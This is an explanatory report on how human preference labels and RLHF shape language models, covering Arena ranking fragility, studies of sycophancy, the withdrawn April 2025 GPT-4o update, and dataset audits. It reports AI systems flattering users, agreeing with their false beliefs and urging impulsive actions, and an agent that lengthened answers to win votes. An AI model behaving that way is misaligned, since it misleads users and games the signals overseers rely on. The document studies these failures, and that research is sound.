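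Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In its search section, 89% of claims were true and answers averaged nearly ten claims, so each answer contained about one false claim on average. Across models, preference correlated positively but only weakly with accuracy, and most of the top models by votes lost points as accuracy was given more weight.

A correlation across models doesn't show how often the less accurate of two answers won, although Arena's records could provide that figure. The accuracy score also depends on automatic fact-checkers, which can make mistakes. It measures whether claims are true, not whether the cited pages support them, so an answer with irrelevant citations could still score well. Even so, the accuracy score is a better remedy than style control for voters who miss errors, because it checks for errors directly.

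### Removing two votes

A ranking can also be unreliable because very few votes can decide which model leads. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the votes that most helped the leader and recalculated the ranking exactly.

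Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, or about 0.003%, was enough to change the top-ranked model. Both votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 to take first place. Losses like these strongly affect the ranking because the Bradley–Terry model gives the stronger model a high chance of winning. In Search Arena, changing the leader required removing 61 of 24,469 records.

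Huang and colleagues chose these votes because removing them would change the ranking most. When they removed a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, the Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 and the Search Arena leader in all 100. The leading models were so close that a few particular votes decided their order, and a user choosing between them would lose little by picking either.

This kind of fragility is different from bias. The researchers ran the same check on 109,892 NBA games, and removing 17 was enough to change the top team. Final scores decide those games, so a ranking can be fragile even when no result was misjudged. If every voter preferred the answer with more links, the model that cited most would win by a wide margin, and removing a few votes would not change its rank. More votes can help separate two close models, but when voters share a preference for links, more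 votes only make the resulting ranking look more certain.

The most robust ranking in the study came from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts explain this robustness. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

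Two odd votes among 57,477 would barely affect a reward model, but the check still helps find votes worth reviewing. GPT-5.1 judged both of the decisive votes in Chatbot Arena to be atypical of what users prefer. A developer should not delete votes for that reason alone, because when most voters miss an error, the vote of someone who catches it is also atypical.

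## Agreement with users' mistakes and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People often include their own opinion in a question. For example, someone might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. A rater may then prefer the answer that agrees, even if it is false, and a model trained on such choices can learn to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistant Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then looked for a cause in the preference data.

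### Features that predict the label

They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each comparison became a number φ: +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. Logistic regression then fitted a weight α to every feature:

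P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

These weights correspond to the weights for correctness and polish in the invented dataset. On held-out pairs, the regression matched 71.3% of the raters' choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, and it stayed near the top when the researchers removed a sixth of the data or another feature from the regression. In some of these checks, an authoritative tone was a better predictor, which fits what Hosking and colleagues found about assertive answers. Raters also favored truthful answers.

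However, GPT-4 judged truthfulness, and it may have missed the same errors that the rater missed. The feature for matching beliefs also doesn't distinguish agreement with a correct belief from agreement with a mistaken one. The regression therefore shows that agreeing helps an answer win, but not that agreeing with a mistaken belief does.

### Persuasive agreement against a correction

To test directly for agreement with users' mistakes, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A model instructed to deceive argued for each misconception, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They compared these polished falsehoods with bare corrections, such as "I don't think that's right", and with corrections that explained the error.

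The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is not very surprising, since the bare correction is one short sentence and gives no reasons. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer. The exception was a substantial share of the 33 hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. On these, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time, or in about 15 cases. A few of the 33 are hardly misconceptions, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", and the researchers concede that some of the statements they used may be true.

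Five crowdworkers also chose between the agreeing answer and the explained correction for each misconception, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots these rates but does not give the numbers. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, which probably made them worse at the task. But they were not the users who held the mistaken belief, and the researchers expected this to make their labels more reliable.

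Sharma and colleagues also had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from the deceptive model. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So on these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available about half the time.

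The effect on ordinary training was mixed. When the researchers used the same reward model to select among answers from a model that had not been told to deceive, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. But two of the three increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, as the model became more likely to tailor feedback to what the user likes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

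### Agreement with valid claims

Preferring agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so it matters when a dataset's raters prefer it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, audited hh-rlhf, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On a test set of 299 examples, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched those of a majority of three people 92% of the time.

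The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

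Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery from preference data because raters generally like agreement. In all three datasets, the preference for agreement is stronger when the user makes a valid factual claim than it is overall. But in Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement most when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

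Even labels that reward agreement for good reasons can teach a reward model to favor agreement itself over correctness. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, agreement usually goes with correctness, as polish did in the 90 invented pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a reward model on the data.

### The withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the withdrawal, and gave more technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

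OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation) that night, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which is a wider problem than agreeing with factual mistakes.

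OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes involving feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

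Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some had concerns about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the expert testers' impressions, which it now calls "the wrong call".

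The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI says they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to improve the same kind of rating. A model that wins more approval by agreeing too much will look better in such a test.

### Established facts and suspected causes

OpenAI reports as facts what the update contained, how the tests came out and which evaluation was missing, all of which it was in a position to know. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase.

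In its first statement, OpenAI said without hedging that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second statement is longer, more detailed and less certain, and it is probably the better guide to what OpenAI knew. Neither statement included the weights of the reward signals, the test scores or a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Without that comparison, the thumbs data is a plausible contributor to the problem, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it was a cause or estimate how much it contributed.

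Bhattacharjee and colleagues have now provided some independent evidence about memory. They gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to draw out inappropriate agreement. The profile raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the profiles matched the questions closely, so the experiment shows that personal context can increase sycophancy, but not how often ChatGPT's memory did so in April 2025.

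After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also committed to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as its personality or a tendency to deceive, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

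The new evaluations address the gap most directly because they test for the behaviour itself. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal when people eventually discover that the advice was bad, but someone who never finds out may stay satisfied for years.

### Ratings from the person who asked

A thumbs-up differs from the labels in a preference dataset. The user typically rates one answer without seeing an alternative, so the rating doesn't show whether a better answer was available. The user is also the person whose belief the answer endorses or corrects.

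Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training produces a more sycophantic model when the people who write the prompts also label the answers. Someone whose prompt contains a misconception will mistake an answer that agrees with it for a correct one, whereas an independent rater might recognize the error.

The Meta audit's evidence on this is mixed. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge replies to their own prompts, preferred agreement with invalid moral claims far more strongly than the hh-rlhf crowdworkers did, who were told to choose as if they had written the requests. Across all claims, though, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in hh-rlhf. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of who does the rating.

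### How a mild preference takes over

Suppose the raters' preference for agreement does reach the reward model. Shapira and colleagues work out what training then does with it. The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL penalty, has an exact solution if training works perfectly:

new share of an answer ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

(Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so a β of 0.2 here is 5 in their notation.)

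For example, a starting model might agree with a false belief in a prompt in 20% of its answers and correct the user in the other 80%. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction and β is 0.2, the agreeing answers have a total weight of 0.2 × e^(0.5/0.2) ≈ 2.44, and the corrections have 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The share of agreeing answers then rises from 20% to 2.44 / 3.24, or about 75%.

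Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an advantage of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. This fairly mild preference has raised the model's share of wrong answers from one in five to three in four. The result depends heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 1, the share would rise only to 29%.

The same arithmetic shows how OpenAI's suspicion about its reward signals could be right. If the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 above agreeing answers, training on that signal alone, with the same β of 0.2, would cut wrong agreement from 20% to 2%. If a second signal, based on user ratings, scores agreeing answers 1.0 above corrections, the sum favours agreement by 0.5, and wrong agreement would instead rise to 75%. The primary signal is as good as before, but the second outweighs it. These numbers are invented, and a real system would have more signals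 and messier scores.

In general, answers of the same kind have different rewards, so Shapira and colleagues state the result as a covariance. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that does not. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (12.18 − 1) ≈ 1.79 and the average is 3.24. Dividing gives 0.55, which is the rise from 20% to 75%.

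The factor 0.2 × 0.8 is the variance of A, and it shrinks towards zero as wrong agreement becomes rarer, so training can only amplify answers that the starting model sometimes gives. If the starting model wrongly agreed in only 1% of its answers, the same reward advantage would raise the share to 11%.

Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule, which depends on how the rewards rank the answers. If every answer that agreed with the user's mistake outscored every correction, picking the highest-scoring of six answers from the original model would return an agreeing one 74% of the time.

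### Averages that hide the problem

When optimisation is very weak, whether a model agrees with users' mistakes more or less often depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

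Agreeing answers can win more than half of their comparisons with corrections and still score lower on average. Suppose there are ten agreeing answers. Raters choose each of the first nine over a correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is outrageous, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of these comparisons. Their scores relative to a correction are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which average −0.09. A developer who checked only average rewards would conclude that the reward model slightly favours corrections.

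Strong optimisation can still increase agreement here. With β at 0.2, training nearly eliminates the outrageous answers and raises the share of the other nine, and wrong agreement rises from 20% to 63%. Shapira and colleagues argue more generally that under strong optimisation the highest-scoring answers in each group determine the outcome, so the direction of change can differ from the one the averages suggest.

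### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour wrong agreement, using question-answering prompts released by Sharma and colleagues. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user's stance and 64 from one instructed to be accurate. They scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar across three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

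They then applied best-of-n selection to answers from a different model. Sycophancy rose as n increased on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and fell on the others. This result is nearly guaranteed mathematically, but because the answers came from a different model, the test does show that the measured gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. It may also help explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, since selection can reduce sycophancy on most prompts while increasing it on a large minority.

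The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their stance, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the wording was. Some of the gap could therefore come from a preference for encouraging wording, which could be checked by adding flattery to otherwise unchanged answers. A few of the prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one that asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue.

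### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that prevents training from increasing wrong agreement. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would produce. There is exactly one, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

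λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the rest. In the 20% example, λ = 0.2 × log(12.18) = 0.5, which cancels the advantage, so the share stays at 20%. The penalty stops the increase but does not remove the sycophancy the model started with.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works. They did not train a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty would.

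Knowing when to apply it is harder in practice. The developer has to identify which prompts contain a false belief, and this requires something like a gold label. The developer also has to identify which answers endorse that belief, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For instance, it could leave out the correction without openly agreeing.

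They also suggest that their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges, which would not inherit the raters' biases. Whether rules avoid those biases depends on how developers write them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

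For each of 20 such values, the researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using criteria that emphasised the value, and again using criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was higher when the criteria emphasised the value in all 20 cases, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9%. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising the value gave a higher rate than favouring its opposite in some cases and a lower rate in others.

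## Seven public datasets examined for what they record and leave out

The studies of confidence, citations and agreement each started from a feature the researchers already suspected of swaying raters. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds such features without a predefined list, and applied it to seven public preference datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement with users' claims in three of these: hh-rlhf, the Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment. In a fourth, PRISM, people discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion and ranked answers from different models. The Reddit dataset pairs human-written comments, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety, and the last dataset is the mixture of preference pairs used to train the open Tulu 3 models.

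### From two answers to a list of features

An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then subtract one list from the other:

difference = embedding of answer A − embedding of answer B

Whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels out.

A sparse autoencoder breaks these differences into features. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features at a time. Each dataset has its own autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

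To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5 mini then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. A feature passes only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. The mean correlation was 0.33, so a description is only a rough guide to what its feature measures.

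The last step is the only one that uses the raters' labels. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because answers with it are longer. They convert β into a percentage-point change in win rate between answers of equal length.

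The first three steps show what varies within pairs (the measurable preferences), and the regression shows what predicts the label (the expressed preferences). Developers can check the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

PRISM and Community Alignment show that the way developers generate answers affects how those answers differ. Annotators for both datasets had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers come from a single model that was told to write four answers reflecting diverse values. They have a fairly uniform style and differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

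The features do not capture everything that raters responded to. Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on the features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for hh-rlhf, so they leave out most of what a reward model can learn from the hh-rlhf labels.

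### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table shows some of the expressed preferences. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
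| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |

The Markdown result looks much stronger than the LMSYS result from the same site, where headers, lists and bold text had hardly any effect after controlling for length. The LMSYS regression also controlled for the strength of each model, while Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. If stronger models use more Markdown, some of the 19 points reflect better answers rather than a preference for the formatting.

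Reddit users favoured definitive answers and PRISM annotators marked down definitive opinions, probably because they were discussing different topics. People want a clear recommendation when they ask for practical advice, but may not want a model to take sides when they ask about abortion. PRISM annotators also disliked answers in which the model declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points), so they seem to have wanted a balanced discussion.

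Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel each other out or affect a model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF does not account for disagreement between sources.

A preference can also come from how the answers were generated. In Community Alignment, answers that mention environmental sustainability lose 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because they raised the topic where nobody had asked about it. The model had to produce answers reflecting diverse values, so when a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one answer said to put sustainability first and rent or buy second-hand. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels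 could learn to penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about it. To prevent this, the dataset would need more pairs in which the topic is relevant.

### No measure of correctness

The audit can't show how often raters preferred a wrong answer, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They reasoned that correctness may largely determine the labels on such questions and that text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. One line in their appendix describes the opposite filter, probably by mistake.

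The second reason applies to facts in any kind of question. Two answers that give different dates for the same event have nearly the same embedding, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing for the autoencoder to detect. If the wrong answer also has headings and bullet points, the audit will record a difference in formatting. The researchers suggest that correctness specific to a prompt may be part of what their features miss, which could help explain the large gap in hh-rlhf.

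The small number of features is another limit. Expanding the Community Alignment autoencoder from 32 to 128 features increased the number that were distinct and well described from 24 to 72. The extra features did not improve predictions of the labels, but the shorter list could easily miss a distinction that matters in a few hundred pairs.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues used the strong preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena to test whether they could repair a dataset. In most of the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, one answer justifiably refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting dataset.

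On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, the reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it was systematically choosing unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2%. The paper's abstract reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including maths and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

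This is good evidence that a small set of labels can cause a specific failure, although the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not train a policy with it, so the effect on the answers users would see is unknown.

The repair worked because the dataset already contained the right comparisons and only the labels were wrong. Someone also had to decide that refusing was correct. To do the same for factual errors, a developer would need gold labels to find the pairs to relabel, and could relabel only comparisons that had already been collected.

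### Six omitted cases

Six kinds of comparison matter for correctness and are easy to leave out. The table gives the closest evidence about each in the audit.

| Omitted case | Closest evidence in the seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Polished wrong answer against plain correct one | Formatting varies in many pairs, but the audit did not measure correctness |
| Both answers wrong | Some datasets record ties, which the audit dropped before analysing the labels |
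| Honest "I don't know" against a guess | Features in hh-rlhf and PRISM that combine uncertainty with not answering |
| Question with a false premise | One Reddit feature, with no significant effect |
| Question that raters cannot check or may skip | None |
| Error visible only in a source document | None |

An entry of "none" means that no feature on the published lists matches the case, so it was not one of the main ways the answers differed. The dataset may still contain such pairs.

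The hh-rlhf feature shows why a related feature is not enough, because it covers both answers that express uncertainty and answers that dodge the question. Raters have good reason to mark down an answer that avoids a question the model could answer, but much less reason to mark down an expression of uncertainty when the alternative is an invented fact. A reward model trained on both under the same label may learn to penalise any sign of uncertainty, which is why Movva and colleagues flag this feature as a risk.

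The Reddit feature has the same weakness. It describes answers that respond directly "without redirecting, deferring, or challenging the premise", which combines three different behaviors. Its effect was 1 point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some questions containing mistaken claims in three of these datasets, but correcting the user was apparently too rare to become a separate feature.

Selecting pairs can also remove difficult comparisons. The Reddit data includes a pair only if the winning comment has at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the other. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes close calls and probably many specialist questions that few readers could judge. In the Tulu 3 mixture, two of the strongest predictors of winning are coherent, fluent language (+43 points) and a direct, relevant answer (+41), so some losing answers must have been incoherent or off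 the point. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may not teach subtle truthfulness.

### Ties and "both are bad"

Some cases are lost when raters record their judgements or when developers process those judgements. If both answers are wrong and the rater has to choose one, the choice can affect only the weights of features other than correctness, such as polish.

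*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people reject both answers when they have the option. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and visitors to a website compared the assistants' answers without knowing which was which. They could choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. Of the 1,291 votes that passed quality checks, 1,003 chose a winner, 159 were ties and 129 (about 10%) were "both are bad". In a second round, 134 of 1,319 votes were "both are bad", also about 10%.

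A voter might reject two answers for being too short or unhelpful, or accept two false answers without noticing, so these votes do not show that both answers were factually wrong in 10% of comparisons. Still, if the site had forced a choice, those 129 judgements would have become ordinary preference labels.

Huang and colleagues counted ties and "both are bad" in the same way when they rated the models, as half a vote for each side. In training, a half vote for each side gives the loss

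loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when d is 0, so training pulls the scores together. Since only the gap counts, two excellent answers and two useless ones produce exactly the same training signal. A loss with a separate outcome for ties, such as the one in *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, has the same limitation if "both are bad" goes in as a tie. It keeps tied pairs close together in score, but it cannot lower both scores.

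Many researchers drop ties altogether. Movva and colleagues used ties to find features but not to analyse the labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side, then discards any pair whose votes split evenly, including pairs that every rater called a tie.

Dropping ties makes little difference when ranking models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median tie rate in Chatbot Arena was 21.1% among closely matched models, and that dropping ties makes the gaps between models look larger. Suppose 42 voters choose A, 37 choose B and 21 call a tie. A's share is 53.2% without the ties and 52.5% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model.

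Dropping ties is more serious for a reward model, because Moya, Matlia and colleagues used comparisons like a tie between a polished answer and an equally correct plain one to reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Only the decisive votes remain, and the longer answer won 72% of those in the first round of RSI Arena.

In the second round, each agent received the comparisons involving its own model and had three days to improve it. Four agents used the answers people preferred as the winners in preference pairs, and four others trained their models to imitate them. According to the agents' reports, GLM-5.3 used only decisive votes, which excluded the 58 of its 236 comparisons that had no winner, and Muse Spark 1.3 left out comparisons in which both answers were bad. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model to write longer answers.

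GPT-6 Astra instead wrote 76 corrected answers based on its comparisons. Its model's median answer fell from 519 to 305 tokens, while the model's style-adjusted rating stayed level with that of the reference model. This shows that a developer can use a comparison even when neither answer deserves to win. It doesn't establish that corrections work better than votes, because each agent ran only once and the two rounds had different questions.

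### Adding the missing comparisons

The first case requires pairs in which polish and correctness conflict. A developer can start with a correct answer, change one fact to make a wrong version, and write both versions in a plain and a polished style. The plain correct answer can then be compared with the polished wrong one, and two versions that differ only in style can be labeled a tie. The developer knows which fact was changed, so nobody has to spot the error to assign the gold label. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, uses comparisons of this kind.

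When both answers are wrong, the developer can keep the "both are bad" label and obtain a correct third answer. Pairing the correct answer with each wrong one gives two comparisons that lower the wrong answers' scores relative to the correct one. The corrections also need checking. The 76 that GPT-6 Astra wrote are not human labels, according to its report.

Questions with a false premise should be matched with similar questions whose premise is true. "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" needs an answer that corrects the user, since he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. The same question about the photoelectric effect needs a direct answer. If the dataset contains only questions with false premises, a reward model could learn to favour answers that contradict the user.

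Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, applied the same idea to source documents and to admitting ignorance. They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it. In one condition, the model received that passage among nine irrelevant ones. In the other, the researchers removed the passage and everything else on its topic, so the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. They made three versions of each condition, using a different method to choose the irrelevant passages in each. Four models answered every version of every question, giving 2,400 answers.

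A language model then labelled whether each response attempted an answer. If it did, the model separately judged whether the answer was supported by the passages, matched the reference answer, and was complete. Separate labels matter because an answer can be right but unsupported, or faithful to a passage and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Attempting an answer ranked above abstaining when the passage was present and below it when the passage was missing, so a reward model can't do well by always favouring refusals or always favouring answers.

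Training on this data together with general pairs of the same kind improved accuracy on the legal test by up to 25.6 percentage points. Refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so the researchers had to balance the lengths to get the best results. The test has only 156 pairs, and its labels come from the same model judge as the training labels. An improvement of 16.2 points on a separate set of questions about American housing law is better evidence that the reward model learned something general.

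The 2,400 answers gave 3,600 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 1,220 after discarding ties. This removed any pairs in which both models guessed although the passage was missing, another instance of the "both wrong" case. The researchers could instead have paired each guess with a statement that the evidence was insufficient. They also ranked answers by support before correctness, so a fully supported answer with a wrong conclusion ranks above a correct one with an unsupported detail. A developer who cares most about correct conclusions would reverse that order.

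Outside a controlled document set, it is harder to say when "I don't know" should win. Suppose a developer pairs it with guesses of a certain kind and labels each pair by whether the guess turned out to be right. If the reward model cannot tell the right guesses from the wrong ones, the best fit is

σ(r(guess) − r("I don't know")) = share of guesses that are right

Guessing then scores higher whenever more than half of the guesses are right. For example, that threshold is too low for medical advice, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer. Giving triple weight to every pair with a wrong guess would raise the threshold to 75%.

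When raters cannot check an answer, developers should first let them say so and record why. This label should stay separate from a tie, because a tie is already a usable comparison, while an unchecked pair needs an expert, more time or a source document. Developers should also keep the questions that raters skip. Search Arena released nearly twice as many conversations as votes, and a dataset built from the votes alone omits the rest. People may have left without voting for many reasons, but if they skip hard questions more often than easy ones, the remaining labels will make raters look more reliable than they are. Sending a random sample of the skipped questions to experts would show whether this is happening.

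## Rewritten answers that show reward models exaggerating style

An audit of labels can show which features raters favoured, but not whether a reward model trained on those labels relies on a feature more than people do. Testing that requires pairs of answers that differ in one feature, each judged by people and scored by the reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

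### Rewriting each answer twice

GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to add one feature. For length, for example, the researchers told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But a language model asked to change one thing usually makes other changes too, such as fixing typos or tidying the format, and a reward model may respond to those. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewritten answer to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites.

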